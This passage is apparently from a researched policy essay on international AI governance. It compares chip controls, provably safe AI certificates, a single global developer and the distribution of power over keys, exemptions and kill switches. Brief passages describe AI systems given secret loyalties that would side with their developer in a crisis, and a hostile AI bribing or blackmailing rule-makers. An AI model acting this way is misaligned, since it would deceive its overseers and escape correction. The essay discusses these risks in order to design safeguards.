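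An export control can slow a rival's industry even if some chips are smuggled. A treaty meant to stop every dangerous training run can tolerate much less smuggling, since 1,000 smuggled chips would be enough for the 29-day run. "Mostly successful" is therefore more encouraging for a slowdown than for a ban.

A developer can also avoid controls by renting chips in another country, as Chinese companies did with Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. If so, controlling rented chips can slow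 a developer considerably. But the rule is too new to show whether governments can enforce it.

Enforcement requires inspectors to know who is using the chips as well as where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a method it rates as novel and relatively invasive. A customer could divide its work among several companies, so auditors would have to compare the companies' records.

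Open-weight models escape these controls more completely, because anyone can copy a model's files and a chip register can't record who has them. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers can improve an existing model by training it further or letting it do more computing before it answers, and they can train a new model on its outputs. MIRI's draft prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP, but sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared, could reach that limit in roughly two and a half to six months, depending on the precision of their arithmetic.

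This weakens every approach, but it weakens the strong version of provably safe AI most. MIRI's draft and a slowdown both let people keep running existing models. The strong version does not, so it would have to control every chip that can run one, but Petrie and colleagues accept that the hardware they propose could govern only frontier AI.

### Where certificates could replace inspection

The strong version of provably safe AI would need the same chip controls as a ban. Inspectors would have to track new chips, register old ones and look for hidden clusters. They would also have to verify that every chip has a working proof checker, so someone would have to modify, replace or disable the 20 million existing chips.

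Provably safe AI would require the largest search for chips of any of these approaches. Once inspectors had finished that search, they would need much less access to secrets. They could stop auditing training logs and testing rivals' models, because the chips would not run unproved code. They would also have less reason to monitor researchers, at least while few chips remained outside the system. Certificates could therefore replace the checks that intrude most on companies and scientists.

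For the weaker version, South can rely on a certificate and a few visits to one control room instead of access to North's AI. This is much less work than any worldwide register would require.

| What inspectors check | Provably safe AI, strong version | Provably safe AI, weaker version | Ban | Slowdown among rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and location of chips | All powerful chips, with a working proof checker in each | Only the machines that serve the particular use | All AI chips except very small clusters | All large clusters, and small ones too if the limit is strict |
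| Amount of computing | Not needed if every chip runs only proved code | Not needed | Essential, through audits, partial re-running or on-chip meters | Needed if the limit is on computing |
| Kind of computing | The chip checks the proof, so inspectors need not see the work | Only what the gatekeeper controls | Training or ordinary use, and whether anyone is doing banned research | How much AI is contributing to AI research |
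| Properties of the model | The certificate replaces most tests, if the world model and specification are sound | The gatekeeper's certificate replaces tests of the AI | Mostly unnecessary until states consider exemptions or lifting the ban | Essential, through repeated tests of each new model |
| Match between machine and certificate | Essential on every chip | Essential on a few machines | Not needed, unless certificates support an exemption | Needed only to show that the tested model is the one in use |

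## Whether provably safe AI needs a single global developer

Some supporters of safety proofs have proposed that only one organisation in the world be legally allowed to build the most capable AI. This would make inspectors' work easier, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. But every other developer would have to stop, which requires about as much coordination as a ban, so having a single developer would make provable safety much harder to coordinate.

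### Rules, checks, chips and construction

Central control of AI can mean at least four things, and a treaty could centralise any of them without the rest:

- writing the rules, which includes choosing the safety specification, the world model and the acceptable risk
- checking the proofs
- controlling the chips
- building the AI itself

Tegmark and Omohundro's chip rule requires some global coordination. A chip in Brazil must refuse to run the same dangerous programs as a chip in Japan, so a minimum set of rules and control of the chips must extend everywhere. The proofs need a common format, but no central office has to check them, because each government can run its own copy of the checker. The rule doesn't limit who builds the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Any argument for a single developer must therefore rest on something other than how proofs work.

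### The case for one developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Only this facility could train models above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that MIRI's researchers later chose for their draft treaty. MAGIC would first try to build "provably safe" models as capable as existing ones, then gradually make them more capable. If its researchers could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The plan therefore bans everyone else from training models above the threshold and requires the one remaining developer to prove its models safe. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

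*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a middle tier, in which companies could train models somewhat below the ceiling if a MAGIC-certified national regulator accepted their evidence of safety. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model, and regulators would practise using it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The main argument for MAGIC is that it would end the race, because a sole developer has no competitor to lose to if its safer designs cost more or do less. But most of this effect comes from the moratorium on everyone else, which would end the race just as well if MAGIC built nothing. A rule that every developer must supply a proof would also stop companies from winning by skipping safety, although they might still press regulators to accept a looser specification.

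Security is a better reason for having a single developer. If each of ten laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves in a given year, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them does. A single laboratory with the same defences has a 5 per cent chance, though every thief would target it. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, vet its scientists strictly and let each group know only part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But it hid the project much less well from the Soviet Union than from the public. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the project, was a Soviet spy.

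Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller black-box model. The method would leave less of the AI unexplained, but anyone who applied it to the largest models could make them far more capable.

For similar reasons, ARIA first planned to put all the machine-learning work of its Safeguarded AI programme into one British organisation. Dalrymple warned in his thesis for the programme that success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. A method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a criminal's specification. The organisation would have kept most of its inventions as trade secrets, and a board with no other mission would have weighed the benefits and risks to humanity before each release. It could have shared safety information with similar bodies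 abroad, so ARIA was planning one secure developer for its own programme and not for the world. ARIA cancelled this work because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide most of the same ability. That expectation also weakens the argument for secrecy, since keeping a method secret does little good once others can find it themselves.

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would have had many builders but only one system. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain it in four steps (Davidad is Dalrymple's online name):

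1. AI helps experts write a formal model of the world, and governments and other parties state which outcomes they want to avoid.
2. AI develops candidate plans inside the model and proves limits on how likely they are to cause those outcomes. A bargaining procedure then picks one plan.
3. People examine the chosen plan by other means, such as trying to make it fail.
4. AI carries out the plan for a limited time, perhaps a week, after which people can start again if they dislike the results.

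The bargaining could work in several ways. One standard rule multiplies each plan's value to North by its value to South and picks the plan with the highest product. If one plan is worth 9 to North and 2 to South, and another is worth 5 to each, the rule picks the second, because 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 2.

Dalrymple wanted an international consortium by 2029, with many companies and countries contributing what they did best, and compared the project to the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. Agreement would still have been difficult. Kolly and Segerie expected that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and one of the two later called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought".

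### Many developers and a shared checker

The programme in Dalrymple's thesis also had an open half, in which anyone could use the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs, and the program that checks them. Dalrymple described these tools as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", with which countries could check certificates from one another's AI. Contributors could patent their work only if they promised not to use the patents aggressively, since a patchwork of private rights might have got in the way. Dividing the work here is sensible because everyone is safer if a rival copies the checker, but not if it copies a powerful training method.

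With a shared checker, many developers could work under the same rules. States would give up much less than with a single global developer, because they could keep their own AI companies. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that having many developers try different approaches would probably bring faster progress on safety than one laboratory could make. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although it would be harder to guard.

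But the developers would have to share a limit on total risk as well as a checker. If ten developers each hold a certificate that allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 1 per cent. With a hundred developers it is nearly 10 per cent. A regulator would have to tighten every certificate as new developers joined, or limit the number of licences.

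Separate developers would also have to account for one another's AIs. The grid that North and South share must stay within 0.5 hertz of its target frequency. Outside disturbances can add up to 0.1, so North's gatekeeper permits any action that leaves the frequency within 0.4 hertz of the target. If South installs an identical controller with an identical proof, the two can make the grid unsafe. When the frequency is 0.3 hertz too high, each AI might propose an action that raises it by another 0.1. Each gatekeeper calculates a result of 0.4 and permits the action. Together the actions raise it to 0.5, and a disturbance of 0.1 then pushes the grid outside its safe band. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes that no other controller is acting on the grid.

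The two states could fix this by tightening both limits to 0.35 hertz and agreeing that neither AI may increase the deviation by more than 0.05 hertz in one second. The worst case is then 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, which is exactly 0.5 hertz. A single developer would probably have noticed the problem while designing both controllers. With several developers, somebody has to keep track of what each system assumes about the others. The general problem is how to build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts, which Dalrymple's thesis lists as an open question.

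If a shared world model contains a mistake, every certificate that relies on it may fail at the same time, so regulators need a way to find and withdraw all of those certificates.

None of this restrains a developer who stays outside the scheme. Suppose nine developers have certificates with the 0.1 per cent limit, and a tenth, without a proof, runs a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is nearly 11 per cent, almost all of it from the tenth developer. Having a single official developer would make outsiders easier to recognise but would not stop them, because MAGIC also depends on states to do that by controlling chips.

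### Designs between one developer and many

Belfield divides the work among different institutions. National regulators would write and enforce the rules. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would harmonise those rules and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would withhold advanced chips from states that did not comply. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would build the AI. This plan is easier to start than MAGIC because states could begin with the regulators and add the partnership years later.

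Belfield compares the partnership with purely private and purely national projects, ranking it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. Feasibility would become a bigger problem later, when the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects and might become the only permitted buyer of the best chips. Even then it would not be a global monopoly, because China would still have its own developers. Belfield thinks a joint project with China "is neither feasible nor desirable", partly because of espionage.

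Certificates could be especially useful between two such rivals. Belfield suggests that the partnership reassure its adversaries by sending them redacted risk assessments. A proof that the adversaries could check themselves would be more convincing. Belfield also describes chips that start a large training run only when every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each state could then veto the other's runs without a shared laboratory.

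*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University, proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that cannot keep up with the United States and China alone, pool computers, researchers and data, with a few core facilities. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than those two. The aim is to protect the members' independence, so the partnership would add a frontier developer to the existing ones. That could make restraint harder, because each developer would have one more rival to trust. But the partnership would specialise in reliable AI for industries that need it, so it could become the first large developer with a commercial reason to offer proofs. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint, also helped write the guaranteed safe AI framework.

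### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once proposed a single global developer for atomic energy. In early 1946 it had the world's only atomic bombs and expected other countries to catch up. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a way to prevent an arms race. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on bombs, because most steps towards atomic power were also steps towards a weapon. A single uranium plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. The inspectorate would also have to do its own research to recognise a secret factory that used a new invention. The committee recommended giving the dangerous work to an international authority.

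Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a modified version to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and other safer projects under licence. Baruch argued that this arrangement would simplify inspection, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be an "unambiguous danger signal". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. No country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, which would have limited what any one host could seize, a protection that MAGIC's single site would lack.

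The Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan within days with a rival plan. It objected that the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else submitted to control, and that the United States would dominate the authority. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Diplomats kept arguing until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

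ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from the group that Miotti founded, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives this some support. States created the agency in 1957 with much weaker powers than the failed plan for common ownership had proposed, and many countries accepted its inspections. But several countries still built bombs, and with superintelligence even one such failure could be disastrous.

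A single failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies build most AI, that its methods are widely known, and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. A country with enough bombs to retaliate after an attack also gains little from more of them, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. These differences make a monopoly harder to agree on than it was in 1946. Other differences favour a monopoly, since the great powers know more about one another now and fewer companies control the supplies for AI than for nuclear technology. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 makers of each controlled nuclear item, but only one to three companies at many steps in the production of AI chips.

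A seized AI model would also be usable sooner than a seized nuclear plant. Baruch estimated that a country that took over one of the authority's plants might need a year to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. Someone who stole a finished model could use it as soon as they had the chips to run it.

The comparison is weakest on the reason for common ownership. Acheson's committee wanted it because the same plant could serve peace or war, and inspectors could not separate the two uses. A chip that ran only proved code would separate them, so a chip rule that worked would remove the main argument for a monopoly. The committee's point about research would still hold, because somebody would have to keep looking for flaws in the chips and the specifications. Inspectors with their own laboratory would do this better, but they would not have to be the only people building AI.

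### What each version would have to centralise

| Task | Strong version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | A worldwide minimum, with a limit on total risk | Only the parties who share a risk need to agree |
| Checking proofs | One public standard, with a copy of the checker on every powerful chip | A checker that those parties trust |
| Controlling chips | Worldwide | Only the machines that do the particular job |
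| Building the AI | Any number of developers, once proofs and chips work | Any number of developers |

Most arguments for a single developer are arguments for a moratorium, tight security or secrecy about a few methods, and states can have all of these with several developers. A central laboratory would be most useful while states were waiting for the safety proofs. They would already be enforcing something close to a ban, and one or a few secure laboratories could do the research needed to lift the ban without publishing anything dangerous.

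A single global laboratory would make the agreement harder to reach, because states would have to accept everything a ban requires and also settle where the laboratory is, who works there and who sees the results. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A country outside the laboratory might object, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that it was giving up its own programme while others kept the knowledge.

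The weaker version of provably safe AI does not require a single developer. A grid operator can buy its AI from any developer as long as the gatekeeper works, and two neighbouring countries can agree on a checker without the consent of other countries.

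## Who would hold power under each arrangement

Anyone who can stop a dangerous training run anywhere in the world can also stop a harmless one that belongs to a political opponent. States and companies will consider this before they sign anything, so the fear of abuse makes agreement harder to reach even if no abuse happens.

### The case that these rules endanger freedom

Under a ban, the danger to freedom grows with time. Training with 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability threefold each year, the same capability would cost about $4,000 five years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors who began by monitoring large data centres would eventually have to monitor anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend. Governments could try to restrict improvements in algorithms instead, but that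 would mean policing what people research, teach and publish.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a surveillance system in which everybody wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings for forbidden work, and officers follow up anything suspicious. A ban on AI development would not start out like this, but it could lead there, because each time training became cheaper, governments would have to choose between more surveillance and a weaker ban. People who had lived under surveillance for decades might not easily get their freedoms back.

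The strong version of provably safe AI needs less surveillance of users because the chips themselves enforce the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro want compliance guaranteed by physics, "not by fear of sanctions from a court". This is a great advantage against a rogue AI but a serious problem under a bad government, because people have often softened bad laws by declining to apply them, and a chip would enforce them as written. In eighteenth-century England, for example, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often saved thieves by valuing expensive goods at 39 shillings.

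The same rigidity could protect people. If a specification forbade AI to track dissidents, neither criminals nor the secret police could bypass it. So a great deal depends on who can change the specification.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make disobedience much rarer, with or without special chips. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a president or chief executive could replace them with systems that obey only one person. A developer could also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the army but would side with the developer in a crisis. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

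A gatekeeper could help against an AI with a secret loyalty, because it checks what the AI does regardless of whom the AI serves. It would not help if the people who gave the AI that loyalty had also written the specification the gatekeeper checks against.

### Four routes to unaccountable power

Writing the specification is the least visible route to power. If North's ruling party wrote the rules for the grid controller, it could make towns that voted for the opposition always lose electricity first during a shortage. The certificate would still be valid because it covers only the grid's frequency.

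With general-purpose AI, the specification could also cover what people are allowed to read. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warns that a government could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The free-market James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since many countries have licensed medicines for decades without using the licences against their opponents, although the comparison is imperfect because AI models answer questions about elections.

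Whoever controls the cryptographic keys that allow chips to run also holds power. If each chip needs a new token every week, the issuer can shut down a data centre by withholding tokens for a week. Anyone who can sign updates to the chips' software has even more power, because they can change the token requirement itself. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each block the other country's monitored training runs, but neither could switch off the models that people already use.

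Armed forces will probably ask for exemptions. They may say that a missile defence system cannot wait for a proof check, or that a specification would reveal military secrets. Both concerns are reasonable, but an exemption could leave the government with the only unrestricted AI in the country, the kind of sole access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Governments can push hard for unrestricted use. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Anthropic because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans.

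The last route to power is to own the only powerful AI. A treaty that created a single global developer would provide this route by design, but a company or state could also gain sole ownership by winning an unregulated race.

| Source of power | Provably safe AI, strong version | Provably safe AI, weaker version | Ban | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Decides what every powerful chip may do | Decides what one system may do | Matters mainly for banned research and for lifting the ban | Decides which models are safe enough to continue |
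| Holding the keys | Can stop any powerful chip | Can stop one system | Can block new training, but not existing models | Can delay a new model |
| Granting exemptions | Gives the exempt party the only unrestricted AI | Matters little, since others can already build unrestricted AI | Gives the exempt party the only new models | Gives the exempt party new models earlier |
| Owning the only powerful AI | Possible if few developers can produce the proofs | Possible, because the race continues | Unlikely until somebody cheats or the ban ends | Possible if the leader keeps its lead |

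The strong version of provably safe AI creates the most power over other people's computers. The weaker version creates the least, but it also does the least to prevent someone from winning the AI race and dominating everyone else.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The United States used these powers on a small scale in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic could not reliably check its users'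 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any such workaround. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

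Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior administration official's complaint that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Another official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before it imposed the controls. The government reportedly wanted the models locked down for a few weeks while it strengthened its own defences.

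A government can reasonably want that, and a company should not decide alone what risks everyone else will face. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts this but still calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for danger and acted after the models were in use. Export controls were also an odd tool, since Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes them as laws about transferring sensitive technology, which the government had stretched to cover using a model.

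On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of named "trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. No order required this, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. The Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bove (2026) reports Lutnick's explanation that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a term that could cover fixing a security flaw or almost anything else.

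Secret exemptions are especially easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

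The quick reversal is somewhat reassuring, but the same department imposed and lifted the controls. Anthropic had time to protest in public because people had to carry out the order. If the government had issued the tokens for Anthropic's chips, it could have stopped both models without asking the company to do anything.

### The case for several developers

Many critics of central control would rather have several developers keep one another in check. Hadshar and Davidson argue for this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers merging all Western development of artificial general intelligence into one project. They call the paper a rough research note and stress their uncertainty, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

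Competing developers have the expertise to discover one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. If they merged, far fewer outsiders could detect a secret loyalty. Competitors also have to sell their best models to keep up. A sole developer could keep its best model for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker. A single project would probably work very closely with the government. Several projects would each keep more independence, because a president has limited attention.

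Rules could limit the power of a merged project, for example by requiring it to let many companies sell access to its models or by barring it from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company with competitors loses customers if it mistreats them, but a rule restrains a monopoly only until somebody repeals it or the monopoly becomes powerful enough to ignore it.

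They are less sure about security and the race with China. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more serious attacks. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead, giving the country time to slow down later, but China might pool its own chips in response. A single global developer would avoid that race if China joined. It would also remove the last rival that could expose the project's misconduct, so the argument about power applies to it even more strongly. Even *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which takes no position on merging, accepts that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

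However, competition does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. A race can end with one winner, and Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a merger would matter less if power were going to concentrate anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world. They note that corporations have become increasingly good at capturing their regulators.

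Rivals can also check some abuses better than others. A developer can expose a competitor's lies or offer that competitor's customers a better product, but it cannot recall a virus that the competitor's AI has helped someone release. As an alternative to licensing, the James Madison Institute proposes that companies voluntarily share models that have new capabilities with a government testing centre a few weeks before release. This would give the government very little power to abuse, but it would also leave the government with little means of stopping a company that ignored the results.

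One advantage of provable safety is that a government could not use it to enforce a completely secret rule, because developers cannot prove that a system meets a specification they have never seen. If the specification were published, critics could point to any biased clause. But publication is not always possible, since a list of dangerous DNA sequences, for example, could help a terrorist. A government could also show its specification only to companies that promised to keep it secret.

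### Who votes on the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro would let people update their contracts by vote, but somebody has to choose the voting procedure, and that choice would determine the outcome of many later votes.

With one vote per state, two-thirds of the United Nations' 193 members could change the rules while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. If votes were allocated by population, India and China would cast more than a third of them. Voting by computing power would favour the United States and reward every country for building more data centres. None of these systems is obviously fair, and states would know who benefited from each one before agreeing to it.

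Another contract could specify how to change the voting procedure, but somebody would have to write that contract too. At some point people must just agree, as they do when they adopt a constitution. Judges can reinterpret a constitution and citizens can overthrow it, but if the highest contract contained a mistake and no means of correcting it, people would have to replace the chips.

A small committee would decide more quickly, but Tegmark and Omohundro advise against giving small groups so much power, partly because a hostile AI could bribe, blackmail or persuade their members. They acknowledge that designing contracts that serve people well will take "enormous work".

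### Splitting the keys

One safeguard is to split a key so that several parties must use their shares together. Suppose five parties share control over whether a restricted training run can go ahead. Each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive request and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified one, whatever the others do.

| Parties that must agree | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a justified request succeeds |
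|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of the five parties prevents nearly all abuse and blocks almost no justified requests. But this calculation holds only if the parties decide independently. Five agencies whose heads all answer to one president are closer to a single keyholder than to five. Rival states would be much more independent, but they would also refuse more justified requests. If each approved only 60 per cent of them, a justified request would get at least three approvals 68 per cent of the time.

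Even a well-designed key can fail through carelessness. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date stops a government from keeping an emergency power simply because nobody repeals it. In an international agreement, though, it may only change who has the veto. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force without the other's agreement, whereas a treaty that expired unless both renewed it would let either one end the ban. Renewal by majority vote would avoid both problems, but neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote it on something so important.

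Negotiators would also have to decide what the chips do when permission expires. If the chips stop, anyone who can block a renewal can shut down other people's computers. If the chips keep running without restrictions, a diplomatic deadlock could release the AI that the agreement was meant to contain.

Putting an expiry date on each order would be safer than putting one on the whole system. For example, a government might be allowed to withdraw a model for 30 days, after which the legislature would have to vote to extend the order. Officials could still act quickly, but an order they issued alone would last no more than 30 days. The vote would offer little protection if the legislature always did what the president wanted.

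### Courts and appeals

Courts can protect a company that the government wants to punish. In the Pentagon dispute, a preliminary injunction kept the sanctions on Anthropic from taking effect. EFF, which had supported Anthropic in court, estimates that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

Just Security predicted that any mandatory AI permit without a basis in law "would be immediately frustrated by the courts". But the Commerce Department relied on existing export law for its controls in June. It lifted them after 18 days, much less time than most lawsuits take, so a government can do a lot of damage before a judge hears the arguments.

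The Center for American Progress wants any order against a model to come with mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". If officials could act first and justify the order within days, these checks would cause little delay in a real emergency. They would reduce secrecy somewhat, since judges would need to see the evidence.

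Automatic enforcement makes appeals harder. A court can order officials to release a prisoner, but its judgment has no effect on a chip until somebody signs new instructions. At least one keyholder would have to be legally bound to obey the court. In disputes between states, the court would also need authority over the United States and China, and a great power that insists on a veto is unlikely to accept that authority.

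### Separating the people who write rules from the people who enforce them

In June the same government department chose the target, decided what the danger was and granted the exemptions. According to the Atlantic Council, classified tests by the National Security Agency help determine which models the new American framework covers. The Council's article discusses having Congress divide the agencies' responsibilities by law. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need help from another agency, which would apply a rule written in advance for every company.

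Separating control of the chips from rule-writing would make mistakes slower to correct. If someone discovered a dangerous gap in a specification, the agency that controlled the chips would have to wait for the other agency to rewrite the rule. Giving the chip agency a short-term emergency power would help. Separation also achieves little if one leader can dismiss the heads of both agencies.

Exemptions for armed forces need similar treatment, because secrecy and force are already concentrated there. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and spreading access to powerful capabilities among several bodies. An army could also buy AI from more than one supplier, so that if one company's AI had a secret loyalty, it would not control all the army's weapons.

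Proofs could provide part of this protection. Engineers could define a no-fly zone for armed drones over the national parliament far more precisely than they could define loyalty to the constitution. The army would lose some flexibility in an emergency, and the protection would last only as long as generals could not change the zone themselves.

### A central body that its members can switch off

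The most ambitious safeguard is a multi-sovereign design, in which an international organisation would run most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities and could cut off any user. Member states would monitor the facilities and could shut them down, at first through shared off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone. The design develops an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each great power expects the others to sabotage any AI project that might let it dominate them.

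The off-switches are meant to stop the central body from becoming a tyrant and any one member from taking it over. How well they work depends on how many states must act together. Suppose each of ten states has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown for selfish reasons. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is then 40 per cent a year if any state can act alone, and about 9 per cent if two must agree.

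Requiring six states to agree to a shutdown would make wrongful shutdowns extremely rare, but it could also allow a real takeover. If each state has an even chance of noticing the takeover in time, there is a 62 per cent chance that fewer than six will. With a requirement of two, the chance that too few notice is only about 1 per cent. A low threshold therefore looks better in this example, but a group of close allies could easily reach it and threaten a shutdown to win concessions from everyone else.

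Hackers could use the switches too. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that hardware designed to destroy itself during an attack gives attackers a way to disable it. Each additional party that holds a switch gives hackers another place to try to steal one.

The design allows a quick response when the threshold for a shutdown is low, since a few states could halt a dangerous project without waiting for the rest. But it is harder to agree on than almost anything else proposed in this field. States would have to accept a central computing body and let their rivals switch it off. The United States would give up its lead in computing for a share in facilities that China could help to close.

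The off-switches also protect states from one another better than they protect citizens from their own governments. A government with only its fair share of AI could still use it to replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Supporters of the design argue that close cooperation would relieve the competitive pressure to automate armies and bureaucracies. It may relieve the pressure from other states, but a ruler who fears a revolution would still want obedient machines.
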